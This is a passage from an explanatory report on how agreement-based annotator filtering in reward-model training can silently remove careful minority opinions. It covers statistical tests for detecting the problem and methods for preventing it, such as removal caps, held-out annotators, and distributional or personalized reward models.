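Community Notes can also leave a note undecided. Truong and colleagues cite a count in which only 8.3% of all notes reached Helpful status. A reward model, by contrast, scores every response, including those on which its annotators were split. Excluding contested comparisons from the reliability score can protect dissenting annotators, but the model can still favor one side even if those comparisons are excluded from training.

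Developers have one advantage over X, because they can decide who labels what. The simulations worked best when people rated notes from the other side, and a developer could assign annotators with different views to the same comparisons. But paid annotators may feel more pressure to conform than volunteers, because they could lose income rather than just the ability to write notes.

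## How can a self-confirming consensus be detected?

Suppose two developers each end up with the 60 careful members of group A from the two-group example. One removed 40 random clickers from the pool, and the other removed the 40 careful members of group B. The retained labels look the same in both projects, as do their agreement, kappa and loss. Only the second project has lost an opinion, and no statistic computed from the retained labels can reveal this. To detect the missing opinion, a developer needs the removed labels or the opinions of people who were never subject to the filter.

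A developer who kept the removed labels can run some tests at little cost beyond computing. Other tests require collecting new labels or recruiting new people.

### Comparison with random removal

The developer can rerun each filtering round in a simulation that removes the same number of annotators at random. A few hundred simulations show how much the labels would change merely because the pool got smaller. Fleisig and colleagues used random removal as a baseline in this way, though only for a single pass. In the two-group example, the comparison looks like this:

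| Annotators removed | Contested labels favoring A, after filtering | The same, after random removal (95% of simulations) | Entropy on contested comparisons, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 58% | 0.98 bits |
| 10 | 63% | 55–61% | 0.95 bits |
| 20 | 70% | 54–62% | 0.88 bits |
| 30 | 79% | 53–63% | 0.75 bits |
| 40 | 90% | 52–64% | 0.47 bits |

In the first round, the filter removes ten members of group B and nobody from group A. This result is outside the range expected from random removal, which would produce it only about once in 20,000 tries.

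This result shows that the filter is selective, but a perfect spam filter would be selective too. To tell whether the filter is removing spam or disagreement, the developer can compare the change in entropy on contested comparisons with the change on the rest. A fall confined to contested comparisons is cause for concern. Removing group B produces this pattern, halving entropy on contested comparisons and leaving it at 0.47 bits on shared ones. If ten random clickers had joined the full pool and the filter had removed only them, entropy would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.47 bits on shared comparisons and hardly changed on contested ones.

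Spam annotators who always give the same answer, by contrast, lower entropy. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial annotators who always gave the most common answer, the filter that correctly removed them raised entropy. The choice of measure also matters, because on DICES-350 the filters based on kappa and MACE lowered entropy but not the standard deviation of the labels. A developer who tracked only the standard deviation would have missed the change.

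Another warning sign is a learned score difference that rises on contested comparisons but not on shared ones, as in the example. Scores can spread apart for unrelated reasons, such as longer training, so the developer should also refit a model after removing annotators at random. This check may miss the problem if the difference is already large before filtering.

All of these checks need a list of contested comparisons that stays fixed from round to round. If the developer redraws the list from the retained labels each round, comparisons drop off it as filtering removes the dissenters. The list should be based on the full pool's labels or on the prompts' topics. With only three or four labels per comparison, topics may be safer, because many near-even splits will be due to chance.

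### The people the filter removed

If the project recorded its annotators' backgrounds, the developer can compare exclusion rates between people of different backgrounds. Suppose the pool has 50 annotators from each of two regions, and 30 of the 40 members of group B are from the first region. After one round, the filter might have removed eight people from the first region and two from the second. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it would be easy to dismiss. After four rounds the totals would be 30 and 10, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. Developers should therefore add up exclusions across rounds.

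Unequal removal rates between regions do not prove that the filter removes opinions, because one region might have more spam annotators. Equal rates are only weak evidence that it doesn't, because people with the same background can disagree. If group B's members were spread evenly across the two regions, the filter could remove all of them without creating a gap in the rates.

A more direct test is to measure how often the removed annotators agree with each other. Two careful members of group B agree on a contested comparison 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, because their answers match when both follow their group's view or both make a mistake. They agree with a member of group A only 18% of the time. Annotators who click at random agree with anyone 50% of the time.

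| Pair of annotators | Agreement on contested comparisons |
|---|---|
| Two careful dissenters | 82% |
| A careful dissenter and a careful member of the majority | 18% |
| A random clicker and anyone else | 50% |

The 18% agreement rate is especially informative because random clicking cannot push agreement far below 50% over many comparisons. High agreement among the removed annotators is more ambiguous. If the interface shows everyone the responses in the same order, two people who always click on the left agree with each other every time, but agree with careful annotators only about half the time. If half the removed annotators are dissenters and half are random clickers, their average agreement with each other is only about 58%, so the developer should look for clusters of people instead of relying on the average.

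Measuring agreement among the removed annotators is circular if the developer chooses comparisons because those annotators opposed the majority on them. Even annotators who clicked at random would then appear to form a faction. One solution is to choose the comparisons using half of the removed annotators and measure agreement among the other half.

Even in a real faction, the annotators may agree with each other because they misread the instructions in the same way, share a factual misconception or copy from the same chatbot, rather than because they share a value. To tell which, the developer would have to read the comparisons and, if possible, ask the annotators for their reasons.

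The test also requires several people to have labeled the same comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that they collected only one label for most InstructGPT comparisons to save money. In a project like that, the developer would have to pay several people to relabel a sample.

### One answer key or several

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about their culture, because they have no list of correct answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a method for estimating both the answers and how well each person knows them. The method, which became known as cultural consensus theory, includes a test of whether the group has a single set of answers that its members know to varying degrees.

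The model assumes that person i knows the answer to any question with probability D_i, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. Let M_ij be the share of two-option questions on which persons i and j give the same answer. If they answer independently and share one answer key, then

2M_ij − 1 = D_i × D_j.

The left-hand side corrects for matches due to guessing. Researchers calculate it for every pair of people and apply factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors behind many relationships. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern the factor explains, and each person has a loading on each factor. If there is a single answer key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone should have a positive loading on the first factor. That loading estimates the person's competence. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab,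 Bangladesh* required the first eigenvalue to be more than three times the second.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers from the students' responses alone. It failed on a question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, because most students believed his last name was Burton. A group can therefore pass the eigenvalue test and still be wrong about a particular question.

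In data from Guatemala, one set of answers clearly passed the test and another clearly failed. When 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. When 23 people classified the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative loadings. The researchers repeated the analysis on the 12 people with positive loadings, roughly the people an agreement filter would have kept. That group's answers also failed, so the researchers concluded that these people had no coherent shared belief about hot and cold remedies.

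If the 12 had been a coherent faction, they would have passed the test. In the two-group example, the 60 members of group A pass easily once group B is gone, so the developer has to test the original pool. With enough labels for chance to average out, that pool has eigenvalues of 46.1 and 17.9. Their ratio is 2.6, below the threshold of 3, which is a warning. But if the groups disagreed on 20% of comparisons instead of 30%, the ratio would be 4.3 and the pool would pass, even though 40% of its members still held a different view.

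When applied only to contested comparisons, the test instead yields one factor that explains everything. The ratio looks excellent, but all 40 members of group B have negative loadings, whereas random clickers would have loadings near zero. The signs of the loadings on contested comparisons are therefore a better guide than the ratio on the whole dataset.

Researchers using the test have had the same difficulty with the ratio. *What makes partnerships work?* reports a value of 2.96 as a sign of overall consensus. But when the researchers subtracted the agreement predicted by a single answer key, the remainder still correlated at 0.75 with the original pattern, which suggested that subgroups might hold different beliefs. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose instead checking how well one answer key and the estimated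 competences predict people's responses. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, in *When there is more than one answer key*, examine how to establish that a group has several answer keys and how much each person draws on each one.

Romney and colleagues designed their model for shared knowledge and warn that idiosyncratic preferences need other models. A failed test on comparisons is therefore a reason to look for factions, but it doesn't prove they exist. The test may also be expensive unless the project already has enough overlap between annotators, since having 100 annotators label the same 40 comparisons takes 4,000 labels.

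### Different starting points

Rerunning the loop from several seed models requires more training but no new labels. In the two-group example with a threshold of 0.70, the loop keeps only group A or only group B, depending on the seed, so the two pools have no members in common. The two final models prefer different responses on 30% of comparisons. Large differences between runs are alarming because they mean the choice of seed, not the annotators' labels, decided the result.

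The seeds must differ in how they rank responses. Seeds trained on the same labels will probably favor similar responses, so matching results from them would be weak evidence against a self-confirming consensus. Seeds built on different language models may vary more. The most demanding test uses a seed trained only on the removed annotators' labels. If those annotators share a view, the loop can settle on it. If they clicked at random, the seed will agree with each annotator on only about half of new comparisons, and an agreement threshold of 0.70 will remove everyone from the pool.

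A filter can be harmful even when restarts from different seeds reach the same end point. If the developer removes only ten people per round, both seeds lead to group A, so the restarts agree perfectly even though each removes every member of group B.

### Asking the same question twice

When developers check self-consistency on comparisons, they should show the repeated item with the responses in the opposite order. In the two-group example, a careful annotator from either group chooses the same response both times in 82% of cases, while a random clicker does so in 50%. Someone who always clicks on the same side never does, because the responses have switched sides.

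With 20 repeated comparisons per person and a pass mark of 14, about 5% of careful annotators would fail and about 6% of people clicking at random would pass. Testing a pool of 100 annotators requires 2,000 extra labels. The developer should collect these before filtering, or it will have to persuade the removed annotators to come back.

The result is most useful when compared with each person's agreement with the others. Romney and colleagues cite a study in which people identified varieties of manioc, a root crop, in a garden. Those who agreed most with the group also gave the most consistent answers when asked again, which suggested that agreement reflected knowledge. Members of group B would break this pattern, since they are as self-consistent as group A but agree less with the rest of the pool. If the filter removed many such people, that is a strong warning sign.

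An annotator's ratings of the same item can change for different reasons, depending on the item. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one annotator who rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive, so the annotator may have weighed it differently the second time. Developers should therefore use comparisons where one response is clearly better to look for spam, and contested comparisons to find out whether dissenters hold a settled view. The researchers also suggest rewording items. In their small survey, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts with the same meaning but slightly different wording.

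Some bad annotators easily pass a check of whether they repeat their answers. Someone who always picks the longer response will repeat every answer, and someone who copies a chatbot may repeat nearly all of them. A person who consistently misreads the criterion will pass too. To find such people, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and using differential item functioning analysis, a statistical method that looks for items on which people from different groups differ even though they otherwise answer alike. The developer could also clarify the instructions and ask again. If a disagreement then disappears, it was probably due to a misreading. If it persists, it is more likely to be about values.

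### Held-out annotators

To test for a self-confirming consensus, a developer can collect labels from held-out annotators, who never pass through the filter, and keep those labels out of training. OpenAI ran an early version of this test on InstructGPT. It hired held-out annotators from the same vendors as the training annotators but gave them no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training annotators did.

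In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating the group they left out. The reward models predicted the preferences of annotators in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop was only about 3 percentage points, so the models had not merely learned the habits of the annotators they were trained on.

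Neither experiment could rule out that a minority view had been lost. All five groups in the second experiment consisted of people who had passed the screening, so the people it excluded were missing from both the training data and the test. The first experiment included unscreened people, but their choice was easy. The training annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and a person who disagreed with OpenAI's researchers about some sensitive topics could still have found it much more useful. Both experiments also reported averages over all prompts, which could hide disagreement on a few of them. OpenAI cautioned that its choice of annotators and other influences on the data did not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

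Accuracy can miss the effect of filtering even with a representative held-out group, just as it can on a benchmark. If 60% of the held-out annotators share group A's view and 40% share group B's, the model in the two-group example agrees with them 80% of the time throughout. The loss does reveal the change:

| Annotators removed | Average loss on retained labels | Average loss on held-out labels |
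|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The model becomes more confident about contested comparisons while the held-out annotators remain equally divided. Developers should therefore watch for a loss that falls on retained labels but rises on held-out labels. The average loss changes slowly at first, so they should also check contested comparisons separately. By the last round, the model predicts that 90% of people will choose A's response, but only 58% of held-out annotators do. Labels from 50 new people, each judging one contested comparison, would estimate that 58% to within about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the gap.

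Spam among the held-out annotators would also raise the loss, but it would do so on shared comparisons as well. The developer can screen for spam with repeated items, but screening by agreement would bring the original problem into the test. The test can also miss a self-confirming consensus if every vendor hires people with similar opinions, because new annotators from those vendors will agree with the model's predictions. If the developer keeps adjusting the filter until the held-out results improve, the held-out annotators are no longer independent of the feedback loop.

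### Tracing a bias to particular labels

Influence functions can help identify which training labels caused a poor result on held-out labels. They estimate how the model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, called a validation set, would change if one training label had slightly more weight. If the loss would rise, that label is pulling the model away from the trusted answers. The estimate uses the trained model, so the developer does not have to retrain it thousands of times, leaving out a different label each time.

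Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They planted a bias by reversing 6.6% of the labels to favor longer responses. In a second version, they reversed 4.2% to favor sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user regardless of accuracy. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and ranked the labels by influence, using validation sets in which the preferred responses did not have the bias.

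The method ranked a planted label as more harmful than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy (AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.71). The other ranking methods had AUROCs of about 0.6. The method also caught more of the planted labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

The researchers then looked for length bias in the original labels. People rechecked the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful and judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 to be ties. Of 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. The ranking is therefore a good guide to which labels to recheck, but deleting the flagged labels automatically would remove many correct ones.

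To detect a self-confirming consensus, a developer could build the validation set from held-out annotators' labels on contested comparisons. The developer could also calculate the influence of the removed labels, to estimate which ones would bring the model closer to the held-out annotators if restored. Min and colleagues did not test this use. If only members of group A supplied the validation labels, the method would flag group B's careful choices as harmful, much as the original filter did.

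Once trusted labels exist, the method is fairly quick to run. It detected the planted biases with as few as 50 validation comparisons and processed 100,000 training comparisons in about 11 hours. But the validation comparisons must resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUROC fell to 0.62, barely better than the simpler methods. A developer who wants to trace a lost opinion about pet discipline therefore needs held-out labels on similar prompts rather than a general-purpose set of trusted answers.

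## How can the bias be prevented, and at what cost?

An agreement filter gives careful dissenters low scores because it tests them on comparisons about which careful people differ. The most direct remedy is to leave those comparisons out of the reliability score but keep them in the training data. In the two-group example, careful members of both groups score 0.90 on the 70% of comparisons where the groups agree, while random clickers score 0.50. If each person were tested on 20 of these comparisons with a pass mark of 14, about one careful annotator in 400 would fail and about 6% of random clickers would pass.

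### Finding comparisons that should not divide people

The developer has to find contested comparisons without relying on labels that the filter has already affected, because the annotators who remain after filtering may no longer disagree about them.

Labels from the full pool work better, though not perfectly. Suppose three people from the full pool label each comparison, and the developer scores everyone else on the comparisons where those three were unanimous. About 14% of these comparisons will still be contested, or 5% if the developer asks five people. With three people, careful members of group A score about 0.87 and careful members of group B about 0.82, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 24 points to 5. The developer can't use these comparisons to score the three people who labeled them, because unanimity guarantees that each of them matches the labels, even if one was clicking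 at random.

Developers can also write gold questions, for instance by inserting a wrong date into a sound response. But a developer who thinks that refusing the pet question is plainly right could make it a gold question with refusal as the correct answer, which would remove the three dissenters more efficiently than any agreement filter. Showing each draft question to a few people with different views and dropping any they dispute takes little effort and would catch many such mistakes.

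Easy gold questions test only attention, so an annotator who passes may still be a poor judge of medical answers. Annotators who learn to recognize the questions can answer only those carefully, so the developer has to keep writing new ones.

### Standards from outside the loop

A developer can also set aside trusted labels, exempt from the filter, and compare annotators with them in every round. Skywork's gold reward model extended this idea to comparisons that nobody had checked. Trusted labels can still be biased. If those on contested comparisons all come from group A, careful members of group B will score 0.66 in every round. On those comparisons, the developer should use trusted labels to measure how opinion is divided, not to grade annotators. Trusted labels also go out of date as the chatbot's responses change, so the developer has to keep paying for new ones.

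Response times can help identify careless annotators without relying on which response they chose. Two 300-word responses take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so someone who picks one after five seconds has probably not read them. Fleisig and colleagues note that developers still commonly filter on the labels themselves, even though they could use attention checks or time spent. However, spam annotators can wait before clicking, and Fleisig and colleagues cite work in which genuine annotators failed attention checks for innocent reasons.

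Scoring each annotator against a model fitted without that person's labels prevents the model from memorizing a prolific annotator's mistakes and then scoring them as correct. But it does almost nothing to break the loop for a dissenting group. Leaving out one member of group B raises A's share of the contested labels from 58.0% to 58.5%, so the model still ranks A's response first and the annotator still scores 0.66. Leaving out the whole group would make the model favor A's response more strongly.

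### Asking annotators to reconsider

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated errors from real disagreements by having annotators recheck their own labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. The study counted a label as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

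By this definition, a lone dissenter who stands by an answer is not in error, however many colleagues disagree. About 15% of the distinct labels were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The items still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each, so much of the disagreement was real. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead required at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation, but that rule again lets the majority overrule a dissenter.

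With this method, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to 20 minutes per item. A team could do this for a few hundred disputed comparisons but not for a whole dataset.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested cheaper ways to find the errors. One method ranked labels by how little probability a small language model gave them during training, which is close to what a loss-based filter does. Of the 100 most suspicious labels, only 24 were errors, compared with 15 expected by chance. About half were valid labels on items with more than one acceptable answer, so deleting all 100 would have removed more legitimate variation than error. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, found 46 errors in its top 100, about as many as a ranking based on the other annotators' judgments (47). Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and might do better.

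*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds to estimate each item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators. The two are much harder to tell apart in an ordinary dataset, which has one judgment per person.

Explanations alone are weak evidence of careful judgment. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to choose between AI responses and justify their choices. In 200 trials, the page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. The workers didn't report the switch 91% of the time, and their justifications were similar to genuine ones in length and time spent writing. So a developer can't assume that annotators have a settled preference because they give a fluent reason or spend a normal amount of time writing it. Asking them to look again after a month is a better test, although they might also accept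 a plausible explanation for a choice they would no longer make.

### Limiting the damage

A developer may still mistake dissent for spam, but can limit the harm by capping total removals as a percentage of the original pool. With a cap of 5%, in line with Fleisig and colleagues' advice, the worst outcome in the two-group example is that group B loses five members, which raises A's share of the contested labels from 58% to 61%. The drawback is that the developer has to tolerate any spam above the cap.

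Instead of excluding annotators, the developer can keep everyone and give less weight to labels from less reliable annotators, down to some floor. This can still skew the data. If the floor is one half and all of group B falls to it, 70% of the weighted contested labels favor A, the same share as if the developer had removed 20 of the group's 40 members. With a floor of 0.8, the share is 62%. Unlike removal, weighting lets group B keep labeling new comparisons, and the developer can restore its weight later. But the floor also limits how far the developer can reduce the weight of spam annotators.

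Filtering only once prevents later rounds from building on the first, but a single round can introduce all the bias, as it did with a threshold of 0.70 in the two-group example. A one-round policy therefore also needs a cap.

A developer who repeats the filter can base a stopping rule on the uncontested comparisons. Random clickers score about 0.50 on them, while careful members of group B score 0.90, so the developer should stop when the next candidates for removal score near 0.90. Choosing this rule before filtering begins is safer, because nobody has yet seen agreement rise.

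Developers should also keep the excluded labels and record the reason for each exclusion, because nobody can recheck an exclusion without the label. Storage is cheap, though keeping personal data may bring legal duties. Raw data can also expose other mistakes. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-rated responses. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

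### What one score does to a minority

A reward model that gives each response a single score can neglect a minority's preferences even if the developer removes no annotators. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a standard reward model trained on unlimited, evenly sampled data ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to another response.

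Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for these users, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by 10 points for the others. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels count against it, so the reward model learns to leave it out. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters.

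Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

P(1 over 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate can then have a high mean and a wide spread.

The researchers trained this model on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, without identifying which were which. The share of the variation in scores that the text explains (r²) was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected that the labels followed different standards.

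Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of each range penalizes divisive ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. With this ranking, the two distributional versions did so 20% and 13% of the time, but were about 2 percentage points less accurate on helpfulness.

This approach works without annotator identities, so it cannot show who disagrees, and careless labels can widen a range just as real differences do. In Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences, a similar model was only moderately better than chance at identifying comparisons that people had disagreed on.

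### Separate outputs for annotators

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each annotator's label separately. The classifier processes the text in layers shared across all annotators, then uses a small output layer for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels. In the two-group example, such a model could predict 60 votes for A's response and 40 for B's, and the developer could see the count before deciding how to use it.

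In one test, a model had a separate output for each of 18 annotators, who had labeled 27,665 social media posts for hate speech. A majority vote over these outputs predicted the annotators' majority label slightly better than a model trained only on majority labels did (59.5 against 57.3 on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms). Training took 22 minutes instead of 21. Disagreement among the outputs also correlated with disagreement among the annotators better than standard measures of uncertainty did.

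The method needs many labels from each annotator and a persistent identifier for each, though not a name. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, it did worse than the ordinary model for four of six emotions. When the researchers limited the test to the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better for four of six, although the ranges of results mostly overlapped. That restriction excludes a third of the annotators, so a team that used it would need to check whose opinions it removed.

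These were classifiers, not reward models. Comparison datasets with hundreds of occasional annotators would probably suit the method less well.

### Models that learn a user's preferences

Variational preference learning needs fewer labels from each person. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder that turns several of one person's comparisons into a short list of numbers describing their preferences. The reward model then scores responses using both the text and those numbers. The scores adapt to a new user after they answer perhaps two to eight questions. The developer must know which labels came from the same person, but doesn't need to know anything else about them.

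On simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, a version of the method based on Llama 2 7B predicted 76% of choices, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. The comparison favors the method because the researchers removed most of the cases where the two kinds of user agreed, and no model that gives each response a single score could do well on the rest.

The method can also fail without obvious signs. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model can learn to ignore the numbers that describe the user, a failure called posterior collapse. It then scores responses the same way for everyone, and the developer may believe that the system serves minorities when it doesn't. To prevent this, they create an imaginary opposite for each user, with every choice reversed, and train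 the encoder to give the two users opposite descriptions.

| Method, using Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy with two kinds of user | Accuracy with four kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Distributional | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Variational | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The swap-guided method took almost no extra computing time. Its advantage was clear with four kinds of user but small with two. The variational method, which did well in Poddar and colleagues' tests, did no better here than a single score. All of these users were simulated from GPT-4's ratings, so the table is weak evidence of how well any of the methods would represent real dissenters. The results do suggest a simple check, in which a developer reverses all of one person's labels and sees whether the model's predictions for that person change.

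*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need annotators' identities. It represents each behavior as a point in space, subtracts the rejected behavior from the chosen one in every comparison, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers to a few questions determine how much weight each direction gets. The method predicted preferences more accurately than variational preference learning and took fewer resources to train, but the tests covered simulated driving and robot tasks, not chatbots. The main directions might also reflect length or format instead of disagreement over values.

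None of these methods can represent people whom a filter has already removed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that models that describe users by a few shared features need data from users who differ enough to reveal the features that matter for individual recommendations. Filtering for agreement removes that diversity.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' preferences are stable before personalizing anything. Otherwise, a model with separate outputs for different annotators could mistake fluctuations in someone's ratings for stable preferences. The researchers add that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, so better screening wouldn't remove it.

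### Whose preferences to act on

Even with a model that predicts everyone's preferences, the company still has to decide what the chatbot should do. On the pet question, a majority vote over separate outputs favors the refusal. Ranking responses by the bottom of each range may favor a third response that nobody strongly dislikes, such as advice on training without punishment. A personalized model would give a list of methods to users who resemble the three dissenters, but the company might reasonably forbid that. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats what it means to align a system with "the people" as an unresolved question when people differ. The answer depends partly on whether annotators are standing in for the developers, supplying evidence or representing the public.

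### The harm from keeping bad labels

The strongest objection to caution about filtering is that bad labels damage reward models too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 data are noisy, and warns that reward models memorize the errors. It also finds more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, so some of the labels counted as noisy may reflect differences of opinion, not mistakes.

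There is direct evidence that selection can help. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on a more dependable subset of the same data can produce a better chatbot than one trained on all of it. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that didn't match a model's, which made up 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a summarization dataset, and the language models trained on the result improved more. But the paper used the reversed labels as the correct answers in all of its experiments, so any minority opinion that had been reversed counted as an error.

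Experiments with artificial noise show how much damage to expect from wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models of two sizes. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average score difference between chosen and rejected responses, while the larger model's halved at 33%. With 50% reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses was no better than picking at random.

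A smaller score difference is partly what a well-calibrated model should produce. In the two-group example, reversing 19% of the labels on shared comparisons would halve the best-fitting difference without changing which response wins. The results of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which replaced some training labels with arbitrary ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench, are easier to interpret. Accuracy was 84.3% with no arbitrary labels, 80.4% with 25%, 75.7% with 50% and 53.2% with 100%. In Fleisig and colleagues' two datasets, 15% and 19% of the annotators were spam annotators. If they had all clicked at random, they would have reversed about 8% to 10% of the labels. Keeping them would probably lower a reward model's accuracy by a few points at most.

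Extra labels can compensate for random spam at real expense, but no amount of money can recover an opinion that nobody recorded. On a close comparison, a developer who keeps 15% random labels needs about 18% more labels to match the precision of a perfect spam filter, and one who keeps 19% needs about 23% more.

Non-random errors can do much more harm than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score differences, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. This strengthens the case for catching errors on close comparisons, but it also makes a mistaken filter more dangerous, because filters are least reliable at separating error from opinion on those same comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that accuracy fell sharply as more labels were reversed in direct training of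 language models, though methods designed for noisy labels held up better than ordinary ones.

### Correcting for mistakes without removing anyone

One such method, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assumes that annotators reverse a known share ε of their labels by mistake. It replaces the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε).

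If a share q of the labels favors a response, the best-fitting probability becomes (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). In the two-group example, the slip rate ε is 0.10 and q is 0.58 on contested comparisons, so the corrected probability is 0.60. This equals group A's share of the pool, so the correction removes the effect of slips while preserving the disagreement between the groups. On shared comparisons, the corrected probability is 1, so the developer needs another limit to keep the score difference from growing indefinitely.

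The result depends on how the developer estimates ε. If the estimate is the rate of disagreement with the model, which is 20% in this example, the corrected probability on contested comparisons rises to 0.63, because the calculation treats some genuine disagreement as error. Repeated items give a better estimate. Careful annotators in the example repeat their answer 82% of the time, which implies that they slip on 10% of labels. This method detects random slips but not a consistent misreading of the instructions.

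An annotator's ability can also vary by question. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator is likely to judge a particular comparison. In a test where people were likely to judge poorly, the resulting model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. This approach could give the pharmacist among nine laypeople more influence on questions about doses but not on questions of taste, though someone would still have to decide which annotators are knowledgeable about which subjects.

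### A procedure for a development team

The following steps are a synthesis of the evidence, and nobody has tested them together.

1. Decide what the annotators are for on each kind of comparison, and grade people by agreement only where the answer does not depend on their opinions.
2. Collect several labels per comparison from the full pool, with a pseudonym for each annotator. Repeat about 20 items per person with the responses in the opposite order, and set aside some held-out annotators.
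3. Score reliability on about 20 uncontested comparisons per person, and look for supporting evidence such as implausibly short response times.
4. Filter once, and remove at most 5% of the original pool. Exceed that cap only for people whose carelessness is clear without reference to their opinions.
5. Ask annotators to explain and later reconsider a sample of the disputed labels. If the instructions caused the dispute, rewrite them and collect those labels again.
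6. Train on all the remaining labels, correct for random slips using the repeated items, and use a model that can represent a divided public.
7. Compare its predictions on contested comparisons with the held-out annotators' labels. If the model is more one-sided than they are, restore the excluded labels and find out which step caused the gap.
8. Keep everything that was excluded, and record who decided what the chatbot should do where people disagree.
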